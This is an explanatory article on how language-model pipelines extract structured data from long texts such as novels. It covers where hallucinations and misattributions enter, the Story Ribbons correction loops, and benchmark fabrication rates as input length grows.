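# Hallucination and Correction Loops in Language-Model Pipelines That Extract Data from Long Texts

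## How a long text becomes structured data, and where errors enter

An extraction pipeline is a chain of steps that turns a text into structured records, which are entries with named fields that a program can count, sort and search. Language models now do much of this work. Researchers and companies use them to turn novels into lists of scenes and characters, clinical reports into tables of measurements, and loan agreements into sets of terms. The models make mistakes such as inventing items, altering quotations, attributing real quotations to the wrong person, missing items, and entering one person under two names. Developers therefore often add a correction loop, which checks the extracted items and repairs, replaces or removes those that fail, or asks a model to extract them again.

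One page of a novel is enough to show both the work and the mistakes. In Chapter III of Jane Austen's novel, in the text of Project Gutenberg's *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr. Bingley breaks off dancing to urge his friend Mr. Darcy to find a partner. Elizabeth Bennet, who has none, is sitting close enough to overhear. Darcy answers that Bingley already has "the only handsome girl in the room" and looks at the eldest Miss Bennet, Elizabeth's sister Jane. Bingley recommends the sister sitting behind him. Darcy turns, catches Elizabeth's eye, looks away and says coldly: "She is tolerable: but not handsome enough to tempt me." A pipeline that collects scenes might produce this record:

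| Field | Value | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Darcy refuses to dance and slights Elizabeth, who overhears | Summary of the exchange |
| Location | Assembly room | Named earlier in the chapter |
| Characters | Elizabeth Bennet, Jane Bennet, Mr. Darcy, Mr. Bingley | Jane appears only as "the eldest Miss Bennet" |
| Speaker | Mr. Darcy | The narrator writes only "he" |
| Speaker's emotion | Disdain | A reading of "coldly" and of the words themselves |
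| Quotation | "She is tolerable: but not handsome enough to tempt me" | Exact words |
| Importance (0 to 1) | 0.8 | A judgment |

The schema lists the fields and the type of value each one must hold. Builders usually have the model write the record in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values inside brackets. The model can copy only the quotation directly from the text. The other fields require some inference, from very little for the location to a great deal for the importance.

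### The stages of a pipeline

The first stage splits the book's text file into numbered chunks, each short enough for one call to the model. Goel and Kiraly (2025) explain in *Introducing LangExtract*, which announces an open-source extraction library from Google, that recall can drop when a model must find many facts in one very long input. Their library makes several passes over smaller pieces instead.

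Splitting a text can separate dialogue from the words that identify its speaker. If a cut fell just before Darcy's question "Which do you mean?", the insult's speaker would appear only as "he", and a reader of the new chunk could identify him only from the sentences that follow, where Bingley takes his advice and Darcy walks off. In *EvolvingWorld*, Zong, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro over 57 books to build material for role-playing simulations. When a chunk ended mid-scene, they carried that scene's text over to the start of the next chunk.

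Splitting an extraction task into smaller requests can increase errors. In *Computational Representations of Character Significance in Novels*, Mian, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to count the names, actions, speeches and similar traces of each character in every chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*. When one request covered a whole chapter, all characters and all kinds of trace, the counts were off by 2.18 on average. The researchers then tried shorter chunks, one character at a time and one kind of trace at a time. With any one of these changes, the average error stayed at or below 2.6, but with all three it rose to 9.61 because the model overcounted heavily.

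In the extraction stage, the model receives a chunk, the schema, instructions and often a worked example, and returns one or more records. Goel and Kiraly's sample instructions tell the model to copy exact text without paraphrasing, and the library links each extracted item to its character positions in the source. Their worked example labels Romeo's emotional state in one line as "wonder", a word the line does not contain. So even a pipeline with strict copying rules can have fields that contain interpretation rather than copied text.

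In the next step, checking, a verifier takes the records and the source text and accepts or flags each record. Some records may also be changed at this step. The verifier may be a fixed rule, a search program or another model. In *Story Ribbons*, for example, Yeh, Menon and colleagues (2025) searched each novel for the quotations that their model had returned.

Merging combines the records from all the chunks into one list in which each person and place appears once. Zong and colleagues had the model unify each character's different names and standardise location names. The summarising stage then turns the merged records into chapter summaries, character profiles or counts. Many summarisers work from the records without returning to the book, so if the "tolerable" line is recorded under Bingley's name, his profile will describe a rude man. Zong and colleagues guard against one kind of hasty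 summary by using later scenes as evidence, so a student's resolution to work harder counts as a change of character if a later scene shows the effort. At the output stage, the pipeline writes everything to a file, typically JSON again, for a database or a chart.

### Six kinds of error

The errors differ in what it takes to notice them. All the examples below are made-up faults in the record of the ball.

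| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed record | Importance is "high", where the schema has a number | The record alone |
| Duplicate identity | "Elizabeth Bennet", "Lizzy" and "Eliza" as three people | The records raise the suspicion; the source settles it |
| Fabrication | Darcy: "Her gown is a disgrace" | Record and source: a search finds nothing similar |
| Altered quotation | "She is tolerable, but not pretty enough to tempt me" | Record and source: a search finds a near match |
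| Misattribution | The "tolerable" line under Bingley's name | Record and source: the words are there, so someone must read around them |
| Omission | Jane missing from the characters | Only a rereading of the source |

Malformed records are the easiest errors to find because a program can detect them without checking the source text, but they can still be common. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 35 PDF documents, with a schema for each document type. On company financial filings, which had a schema of 369 fields, no model returned any valid records. Valid form is also weak evidence that the content is correct. For one document type, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the pass rate for content was 12.5%.

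A schema can lead a model to fabricate data by requiring a value that the source doesn't contain. Elizabeth does not speak during the exchange, so the correct entry for her words is an explicit null. If the schema requires text in that field, the model cannot answer correctly and may invent a reply. For this reason, Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between a value, an explicit null, and an absent field. They count a hallucination when the model supplies a value but the correct answer is null, and an omission when the source has a value but the field is absent.

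Misattribution is harder to spot because every part of the record is real. Later in the chapter Mrs. Bennet tells her husband about the evening and exclaims "Not handsome enough to dance with!" A record that attributes those words to Darcy would pass any search for the quotation. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) includes a similar error, "wrong pairing", among seven classes of error. In a wrong pairing, two materials each receive the other's value. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers swapped columns and rows in a human-made table drawn from ten sources and had a language model check the result. The model missed all 40 misplaced cells and cited page numbers in support of them.

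Checking the fields in a record does not reveal omissions. If the record leaves out Jane, a reader could verify every field and find no error. Mian and colleagues report that their language-model methods frequently dropped minor characters, whose absence a reader is least likely to notice.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

In extraction, a hallucination is content that the source text does not contain or does not support. Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic types, but they define the two types differently.

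In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it added something that a reader could not infer from the article, and these terms are still used. More than 70% of the summaries, which came from systems that are now long obsolete, contained at least one hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

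*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave the definitions that became standard, and a later survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), repeats them in substance. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by the source and may be true. A record in which Darcy dances with Elizabeth at the ball is intrinsic, because the narrator names his only two partners and she is not one of them. A record that places the ball in Meryton is extrinsic if the model received only Chapter III, which never names the town, but it is correct, because Chapter IV mentions "the Meryton assembly". A pipeline that compares each record with its own chunk will flag this one, though whether it should depends on whether "the source" means the chunk or the book.

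The same sentence can be classed differently under these two versions. One summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, and Maynez and colleagues classed the error as intrinsic because it recombined terms from the article. The article did not say whether Khan had held the office, so the error looks extrinsic under the 2022 wording.

More recent papers have changed the definitions further. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it. The invented remark about the gown is therefore extrinsic in the 2022 sense but intrinsic in the *HalluLens* sense. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also links extrinsic hallucinations to gaps in what the model knows. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "hallucination" broadly, for content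 that is factually incorrect, self-contradictory or fabricated. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that differences in scores between benchmarks therefore partly reflect differences in definitions.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation state what it takes as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In their opening example, a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The answer is correct about the real world but contradicts the passage. For a pipeline that extracts data from a novel, the novel is normally the authority, unless the builder wants outside knowledge. Goel and Kiraly's library, for example, can add information from the model's training, and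 anyone who uses that option needs to know which fields may contain it.

### Counting errors

To measure errors, researchers compare the output with a key, a list of right answers that people compiled by reading the text. For the exchange at the ball, the key lists four characters: Elizabeth, Jane, Darcy and Bingley. Suppose the pipeline returns Darcy, Bingley, Elizabeth, Lizzy and Mr. Wickham, who enters the novel only later. Three of these five names match the key, and Lizzy counts as a spurious duplicate of Elizabeth.

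- Precision, the share of extracted items that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60.
- Recall, the share of true items that the pipeline extracted, is 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90/1.35 = 0.67.

Removing Lizzy and Wickham would raise precision to 1.00 but leave recall at 0.75, because Jane would still be missing. A correction loop that only deletes bad items cannot improve on those scores.

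The score also depends on what counts as one item. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* counts a whole record as a false positive if the material is wrong, even when the value and unit are right. Ferguson and colleagues score each field separately, using a different test for each. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small margin, and "ABC Corp" may stand for "ABC Corporation". The same output can score much worse under the whole-record rule than field by field.

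### Fields with no single right answer

All of this assumes that an answer key exists. One clearly does for some fields, such as dates, because two careful people will nearly always agree on whether a date is correct. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) reports that gpt-oss:20b, a model small enough to run locally, extracted dates from ultrasound reports with 97.3% accuracy and numbers with 92.7%, while its errors were concentrated in free-text and categorical fields.

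A character's "importance" depends on how it is measured. Mian and colleagues found that Darcy ranks first in *Pride and Prejudice* when characters are ranked by how often others discuss them, but Elizabeth ranks first when they are ranked by how often they discuss others. Across the wider set of novels, a ranking based on who appears together and one based on who talks to whom had the same top character in only 75.3% of books. Each of these rankings measures something a reader might reasonably mean by importance, so if a model returns a score of 0.8 without a stated measure, no one can show that the score is wrong. "Scene" poses a similar problem. Yeh and colleagues learned from the literary scholars they worked with that even scholars have no fixed definition of it.

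In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) examined the emotion labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 short units of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The assistants read the whole book first and could choose up to three of eight emotions for each unit. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. Part of the disagreement is an artefact, because one assistant labelled only 184 units while the others labelled 1,593 and 1,369, and a blank can count as disagreement. But certain pairs of emotions also recurred as alternative readings of the same lines, and Öhman and colleagues argue against treating such differences as errors to be removed by majority vote.

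Darcy's emotion at the ball could be labelled disdain, boredom or irritation; he says he is "in no humour at present" to oblige anyone. A verifier can still confirm that the label is on the permitted list and that the supporting quotation appears in the chapter, and it can reject "joy". But an error rate for this field would mostly measure how often the model chose a different reasonable label from the one in the answer key.

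## A worked case: the Story Ribbons pipeline for novels

Story Ribbons is a program that draws novels and plays as charts. Each character is a coloured ribbon that runs from left to right through the chapters, shifts up or down when the character changes location, and thickens in scenes where the character matters more. Yeh and colleagues designed it at Harvard University over six months with three literary scholars, who co-authored the paper. A novel has no labels for where a scene begins, who is present or what they feel, so the group built an extraction pipeline to produce that data. The pipeline has three correction loops. The group evaluated its output on 36 works, the longest being James Joyce's *Ulysses*.

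### From the book to a data file

The pipeline starts by dividing the book into chapters, the only step that needs human help. The researchers first tried using a language model to find the chapter headings, but it often missed chapters or got the punctuation wrong. This surprised them, since headings look easy to recognise. They suspect the input was too long, because no other step gives the model so much text at once. None of the three correction loops checks for missing text, so they would not have recovered a missed chapter.

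A program then splits each chapter into numbered lines. Yeh and colleagues chose to work on small pieces after finding that a model analysing an entire story at once hallucinated, put events in the wrong order and left out important ones.

Next, the model divides each chapter into scenes. In early trials, the divisions changed from one run to the next. The literary scholars agreed that the most sensible rule was to start a new scene when the location changes, so the group added that rule to the prompt and told the model to explain why it began each new scene. Both changes made the results more consistent. Under the location rule, Chapter III of *Pride and Prejudice* has at least three scenes, because the story moves from the Bennets' house to the ball and back again.

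For each scene, the model writes a summary, names the location, and rates conflict and importance from 0 to 1 and sentiment from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). It also lists the characters present, describes each one's emotion in a phrase such as "excited and carefree", and supplies a direct quotation as evidence. Users can run the same steps on themes instead of characters.

The summarising stage uses these scene records. Each chapter gets a short summary, ratings, a count of its characters and locations, and a description of how each pair of characters interacts. Each character gets a representative quotation, a colour and a group, such as "main characters", and each location gets a quotation. The pipeline then writes everything to one JSON file, which the charts use.

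Most of these steps use GPT-4o mini, which the group chose for its quality, speed and low cost. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to group duplicates because it did better than the GPT model on that task in pilot tests. Several steps run in parallel, so the process is quick. *The Great Gatsby*, at 4,710 lines, took 2.2 minutes, and *Little Women*, at 16,680 lines, took 3.9.

Newer models have superseded both. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025, nine days before Yeh and colleagues presented the system at the IEEE VIS conference. Requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can then no longer make comparisons with it. As a result, nobody can rerun the pipeline with its original two models on Anthropic's own service. The pipeline's error rates describe those two models, and a newer model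 could do much better or fail in different places.

### The three correction loops

GPT-4o mini sometimes invented or altered dialogue, for instance by turning third-person narration into the first person. So once the scene details are complete, a program searches the text for each quotation and accepts only an exact match.

Suppose the model had quoted Darcy as saying "She is tolerable, but not pretty enough to tempt me." The search would fail because Austen wrote "handsome" and used a colon. The pipeline would then replace the quotation with a brief explanation of Darcy's emotions, written by a language model, such as "Mr. Darcy is disdainful and has no wish to dance." A looser search would have found Austen's actual sentence in the chapter, and asking the model again might also have produced it, but the pipeline does neither. The loop's correction rate for quotations is therefore zero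 by design, because it removes false quotations from the data without correcting them.

No step in the published design checks the explanation against the scene. The string search can't, because the explanation isn't supposed to appear in the book. This matters because the quotation was meant to support the emotion label. If the model had wrongly labelled Darcy "jealous", a real quotation could have shown a reader the mistake, but an explanation written to account for his jealousy would probably repeat it. A failed search could also be a sign that the scene contains no evidence for the label, but the pipeline keeps the label in the record.

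Yeh and colleagues also warn that the tool's explanations for many of the model's decisions "may not always be fully faithful" to what went on inside the model. When an emotion has no supporting quotation, the tool shows an explanation in its place, so an attentive user can at least spot these cases.

An exact search also has nothing to say about who spoke. The real "tolerable" line would pass under Bingley's name.

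**Grouping duplicate characters and locations.** In its first pass, GPT-4o mini often treated "Jane", "Jane Bennet" and "Miss Bennet" as different people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups such names to produce the final list of characters, and it groups locations the same way. Grouping by name alone can cause errors, because "Miss Bennet" usually means Jane, the eldest daughter, but Lady Catherine calls Elizabeth "Miss Bennet" when she confronts her late in the novel. If the model merged two different people, no later step would separate them.

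**Merging duplicate character groups.** The model also creates the groups it assigns characters to, and may produce both "Bennet family" and "family members". Claude merges these after the character summaries are finished. A participant in the user study noticed that *Pride and Prejudice* had one group called "main characters" and another called "upper class", although Darcy belongs in both. Merging does not address this problem because the two labels sort characters by different principles. The remedy would be a better set of groups from the start.

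Each loop runs once per story, as Yeh and colleagues also note on the project's website. The pipeline does not retest the data after repairing it.

### Quality checks from crowdsourcing

Yeh and colleagues compare their loops to the quality checks used in crowdsourcing, in which a client pays many people online to do small pieces of a larger job. Crowdsourcing researchers had long faced the same problem of getting reliable results from workers who often make mistakes.

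*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) surveys quality-control methods and distinguishes assessing work from improving it. To assess a result, a client can compare it with a known answer, see whether several workers agree, or have other workers review it. To improve results, the client can filter out the bad ones or pass them to another worker to revise. In these terms, the quotation check in Story Ribbons is an automatic assessment followed by a filter, but the pipeline then adds a new piece of work, the explanation, which is not assessed.

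*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an early crowdsourcing system, a word-processor add-in that sent paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, for shortening or proofreading. About 30% of the results on such open-ended tasks were poor, and some workers added new mistakes. One worker correcting an essay on *Of Mice and Men* changed the text to call the novel a movie.

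The researchers therefore divided the work into three stages, which they called Find-Fix-Verify. Some workers marked passages that needed attention, others rewrote them, and a new group that excluded the rewriters voted on the revisions.

Of 126 suggested shortenings, 37 were ungrammatical, and voters caught only 19 of these. They also rejected 15 grammatical ones, about a sixth of the good suggestions. That left 92 suggestions, 18 of them ungrammatical, so the share of bad suggestions fell from 29% to 20%. Voting worked better in proofreading, where 28 of 62 proposed corrections were ungrammatical. By choosing the best proposal for each passage, voters fixed 29 of the 33 errors that the workers had found. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that the workers were much better at judging text than at writing it.

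Story Ribbons finds a bad quotation and replaces it, but has no step like the vote. A model might not vote reliably, however. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, reviewed 107 papers on crowdsourcing and on chains of model calls. Having models check their own answers improved the output in some studies, but in others models tended to agree with what they had already written, even when it was wrong, and a model judging a debate was more likely to side with a copy of itself.

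A string search has no such bias, which is an advantage of the quotation check. Name grouping may also benefit from using another company's model, although Yeh and colleagues chose Claude for its pilot results and do not mention independence as a reason.

### Real and false quotations in 36 works

Thirty of the 36 works came from Project Gutenberg: 21 novels, five plays, two epic poems and two works of non-fiction. Yeh and colleagues classed 22 of these as well known, because the study-guide publishers SparkNotes and LitCharts both cover them, and the other eight as lesser known. A famous novel may appear many times in a model's training data, so the group also had GPT-4o mini write six new stories that it could not have memorised word for word.

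They then measured what share of the quotations returned by the model were real:

| Quotations | Share that were real |
|---|---|
| From plays | 0.97 |
| From model-written stories | 0.90 |
| From other works | 0.85 |
| About themes | 0.94 |
| About characters | 0.79 |

Plays consist mostly of dialogue labeled with the speaker's name, which probably explains their high score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that quotations about characters were harder because novels often leave the speaker unnamed, so the model must rely on subtle clues. But their measure counts only whether a quotation is real, so a real line attributed to the wrong character still raises the score. The share of character quotations that were both real and correctly attributed is therefore at most 0.79.

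Performance did not differ significantly between long and short works, possibly because the pipeline divides each book before analysing it. Longer scenes did not obviously reduce performance either. Scenes in plays averaged 124 lines, against 52 in the other human-written works, and plays had the best quotations, although their labelled dialogue makes that comparison uneven.

Well-known and lesser-known works also did not differ significantly, but with only eight lesser-known works, this test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The model-written stories are better evidence that accurate quotation doesn't depend on memory, since 90% of the quotations from them were real. However, these stories were short and simple, and the same model wrote them and extracted the quotations, which may have made the sentences easier to reproduce.

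The pipeline's output for *Ulysses* includes 583 quotations, but the paper doesn't say whether they were counted before or after the string search removed false ones. Yeh and colleagues don't give a separate accuracy figure for the novel, but the average for works of its type was 0.85. As an illustration only, if that average applied to *Ulysses*, a count taken before the search would include about 496 real quotations and 87 false or altered ones, or nearly five per chapter. If the count was taken after the search, the model would have returned about 686 quotations and the search would have removed 103. Without the search, a scholar using the chart would meet dozens of lines that Joyce did not write. The search doesn't check the model's explanations, so the scholar still meets dozens of unchecked ones.

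These figures show that the quotation check had many errors to catch, but not how much the loops improved the final data, because the group did not report running the pipeline with and without each loop. For the two grouping loops, the group also did not report how many duplicates Claude joined correctly, how many it missed, or how many different people it merged by mistake.

### Comparison with study guides

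To see whether the pipeline found the right characters, themes and events, Yeh and colleagues compared its output with SparkNotes and LitCharts. They used the novels *Don Quixote*, *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, the plays *Pygmalion* and *Romeo and Juliet*, and Homer's *Odyssey*. They took three chapters or acts from each work, one near the start, one from the middle and one near the end. Characters and themes with different names counted as matching if the names probably meant the same thing, such as "fate" and "the inevitability of fate".

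| | Match with SparkNotes | Match with LitCharts | Overlap between the two guides | Found only by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 94.3% | 83.3% | 44.3% | 42.6% |
| Themes | 73.8% | 72.6% | 36.0% | 91.3% |
| Events | 90.4% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 2.7% |

The guides agree much more about what happens than about which characters and themes to include. Part of the disagreement arises because some lists are longer than others. For *Alice in Wonderland*, SparkNotes lists seven characters and LitCharts lists 19, so even if all seven were on the longer list, the overlap would be only 37% of the combined names.

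The pipeline's lists are longer still. It found 27 characters in *Alice* that SparkNotes leaves out, including the Eaglet and the Baby. The guides name three to five main themes for a work, and the pipeline often named 30 or more. Only 3.1% of themes appeared in all three sources, but this figure is a poor measure of the themes' quality. If 91.3% of all the themes came from the pipeline alone, the three-way overlap could not have exceeded 8.7%, even if every other theme appeared in all three sources.

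A long list is more likely to include the characters in a guide, so the high scores for characters are evidence of good recall but don't measure precision. Most of the characters the pipeline missed were minor or silent, such as Rosaline, whom Romeo loves at the start of the play but who never appears on stage. It also tended to miss more complex themes and those about language or historical background, such as "The Roaring Twenties".

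Events are the most informative part of the comparison because the guides come close to being an answer key for them. The pipeline matched each guide almost as well as the guides matched each other. Its chronology was 100% accurate, but the comparison took one chapter at a time, so it mainly tested the order of events within a chapter. All six works are famous, and the model may have seen summaries of them in training. The test is hard to repeat on obscure novels because they have no guides.

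### Where scenes begin

The group also examined how well the model followed the rule that a new scene starts when the location changes. They sorted all 3,796 scene divisions in the 36 works, leaving out the first scene of each chapter, by the reason the model had given.

A change of location accounted for 72.7% of the divisions. In another 10.6% a character entered or left, and in 10.5% the focus shifted, for example when a conversation turned to a new subject. A character's action accounted for 3.9% and a jump in time for 2.2%. Based on the reasons the model gave, more than a quarter of the divisions, or about 1,000, did not follow the instruction. The share based on a change of location was highest in the model-written stories, at 85.9%.

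Yeh and colleagues based these labels on the explanations and did not report checking them against the text. If the model justified a division by a change of location, the division counts as correct even if the location did not change in the story. The percentages therefore measure whether the stated reasons fit the rule, and they are weaker evidence than a comparison with scenes marked by people. A correction loop could have used the same explanations to flag the roughly one thousand exceptions, but the pipeline has no loop for scene boundaries.

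### What users noticed

Sixteen people tried the tool in one-hour sessions. Five described themselves as expert literary analysts, five as intermediate and six as novices. Each chose a story they already knew and spent about half an hour exploring it.

The grouping loop missed some duplicates. The pipeline listed both Polyphemus and "Cyclops" as characters in *The Odyssey*, although Polyphemus is the Cyclops whom Odysseus blinds. In *The Metamorphosis*, it listed "Gregor's parents" alongside Mr. and Mrs. Samsa. Yeh and colleagues attribute such failures to the model's difficulty in using the context of a scene or of the whole story. Joining Polyphemus and "Cyclops" under one name would fix the first error. But "Gregor's parents" are two people, so merging the phrase with either one would create a new error, and the pipeline would need a way to link a group to its members.

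Users also questioned some entries that were not duplicates. In *The Great Gatsby*, the list of characters included the very minor "First Girl" and Doctor T. J. Eckleburg, who is a pair of eyes on a billboard.

Fourteen of the 16 participants said that unexpected results did not affect their trust in the charts or their experience of using them. Eight said that errors were unsurprising or that some doubt was sensible. One compared the tool to literary criticism, which can interest a reader who doesn't agree with it, and another said that an odd result would make them look more closely at the text.

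Five people were more worried about subjective ratings, especially importance. One complained of having "no idea how accurate it is", even with the model's explanations. Yeh and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the ratings or the summaries, so their evaluation could not have resolved this concern. They noticed that the model often gave characters similar importance scores, so their chart shows a ranking instead. In *The Metamorphosis*, that ranking often put Gregor's sister Grete near the bottom. The user exploring the story thought this might be fair if the ranking reflected how often characters appear, but considered Grete one of the most important characters because her betrayal of Gregor is central to the story's themes.

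That user could object because they knew the story. Another participant and one of the scholars who helped design the tool worried that people who had not read a book would trust the model too much. The study cannot show how such readers would react to the errors, since every participant had chosen a familiar work.

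## Error rates on texts as long as a novel

Yeh and colleagues split every book into small pieces because a model that analysed a whole story at once made more mistakes. Some models can now take in a complete novel, but whether to send it whole or in chunks depends on how fast errors increase with the length of the input. Researchers have measured this on generated documents, an invented book and real novels, and their results differ widely.

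### A novel in tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A rule of thumb for English is four tokens for every three words, so *Pride and Prejudice*, at about 122,000 words, is roughly 160,000 tokens. A model's context window is the most tokens it can handle in one call, including the instructions and the answer.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests reading comprehension on 103 English and Chinese novels. Only 20 are shorter than 128,000 tokens, the limit of older models such as GPT-4o. Another 41 have up to 256,000 tokens, 21 have up to 512,000, and 21 have up to a million. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used limits of about 200,000 tokens for three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and a million for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models with the million-token limit have room for nearly all of these novels,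 but the longest might not fit because companies divide text into tokens differently. Eliav's actual token counts were 1.1 to 1.6 times the estimates.

Even when a book fits in the model's context window, each answer may become less reliable as the input grows. A longer book also has more items to get wrong. If a pipeline extracts N items and each has a probability p of being wrong, the expected number of wrong items is N × p. With p at 2%, a file of 400 records contains 8 wrong ones on average, and a file of 1,600 contains 32. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 400 records are right is 0.98^400, or about 3 in 10,000.

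Splitting the book can keep the error rate per item (p) low, but it does not reduce the number of items (N). In Story Ribbons, the share of real quotations did not differ significantly between long and short works, but at the same error rate, a longer work still produces more false quotations because more are extracted from it.

### Questions that the documents cannot answer

To measure fabrication, a researcher must know what a text does not contain, which is hard to establish for a large collection of real documents. The RIKER method, from *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), solves this problem by generating documents from a database of invented facts. For a set of leases, these facts include the landlords, tenants, dates and amounts, and which clauses each lease has or lacks. A program fills the database, then produces the documents from templates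 that vary the tone, section order and standard wording.

The database is the answer key, so a program can score the answers without a human or model judge. The same people and companies recur consistently across documents, so a question can span several of them. A new random seed produces a fresh collection that no model can have seen in training. Roig claims only that a system that fails on these documents will fail on real ones, and does not claim that a good score guarantees success elsewhere.

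*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) reports a much larger experiment with the same method. It covered 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input. Each model answered questions about documents totaling 32,000 tokens and, if its context window allowed, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Roig ran every model eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

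Some questions were traps: they asked about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents, or about an optional detail that a particular document lacks. A schema that requires Elizabeth's words from a scene in which she is silent creates a similar trap. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions, not of all questions, that a model got wrong. The table uses each model's best result across the temperatures tested.

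| Length of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B) | 0 |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions even at 32,000 tokens. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate changed the most with length. It rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000, an increase that tests on short documents would not have revealed.

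The last row shows zero partly because four of the five models below 10% at 128,000 tokens did not support 200,000 tokens, which left only Qwen3 Next to be tested at that length. The four include GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths.

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate fell for seven of the 26 models. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell the most, from 47% to 28%, but the model answered so few questions correctly at either length that Roig attributes the change in its accuracy to noise. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 H Small also fabricated less, but each lost about ten points of overall accuracy. GLM 4.7 was reasonably accurate, and its fabrication rate fell from 16% to 10%, but the rate rose to 47% at 200,000 tokens.

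A model can be good at finding facts and still invent them often. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each answered about 90% of the ordinary single-document questions correctly, but the fabrication rate was 49.5% for Llama and 3.4% for GLM. If an extraction pipeline were tested only on fields with a value in the source, the two models could be rated as equal, even though Llama would fill in about half of the fields that should be null.

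Long inputs also caused some models to repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. This was worst at a temperature of zero, which many builders choose to make results reproducible. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14% of questions at temperature zero and 2% at temperature one. In a pipeline that writes JSON, an answer cut off at the limit would usually be a malformed record.

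### An invented book read by newer models

Eliav's experiment, published in July 2026, measures fabrication much better. It used the "Book of Veyra", which is more like a reference work than a story. A program generated entries for 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, each with details such as a founding year or a discoverer. The names are new combinations of syllables, so a model cannot know the answers from training.

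Eliav gave five models portions of the book, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long, and presented the same facts as plain text, flowing prose, tables and markdown. Some questions asked for a stated fact, and others for a fact that the book never gives about an entity. A third group contained a false statement, such as a wrong diameter for a star, and asked whether it was right.

Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled 98% to 100% of the stated facts in every format. At longer lengths, the results depended on the model and the format:

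| Model and length | Facts recalled, worst to best format |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 38% to 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 85% to 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% to 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 tokens | 90% to 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 93% to 100% |

Gemini appeared to improve at the greatest length only because each length had its own questions. When Eliav asked one fixed set at both lengths, the scores hardly differed. No format was best throughout. Plain text was by far the worst for Haiku, but at 512,000 tokens Sonnet scored highest with it.

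The models fabricated no answers in 5,760 attempts at the questions about missing facts. Those attempts repeated only 120 different questions across models and formats, so they are weaker evidence than 5,760 different questions would be. The models also rarely agreed with a false statement, but they declined to answer more often as the texts grew longer. On the questions with a false statement, Haiku's refusals rose from none at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000, and Sonnet's from 15% to 79% at 512,000. Three quarters of Sonnet's failures to recall a fact from the longest markdown version were also refusals.

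This makes the perfect score on fabrication harder to interpret. Declining to answer is correct when the fact is missing, so a model that always declined would also score perfectly. At short lengths the models could clearly tell stated facts from missing ones, because they recalled nearly all the stated facts. Near their limits, they may have declined some questions correctly only because they couldn't find anything. In an extraction pipeline, the same failure would omit facts that are in the text.

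The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap in fabrication. Roig tested open-weight models available at the end of 2025, while three of Eliav's five were newer or commercial models from Anthropic and Google. The model's maker cannot fully explain the gap, because Qwen models had different results in the two experiments. Eliav's other two models were Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and they fabricated nothing. In Roig's test at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 32B fabricated 21% of the time and Qwen3 30B-A3B 36%.

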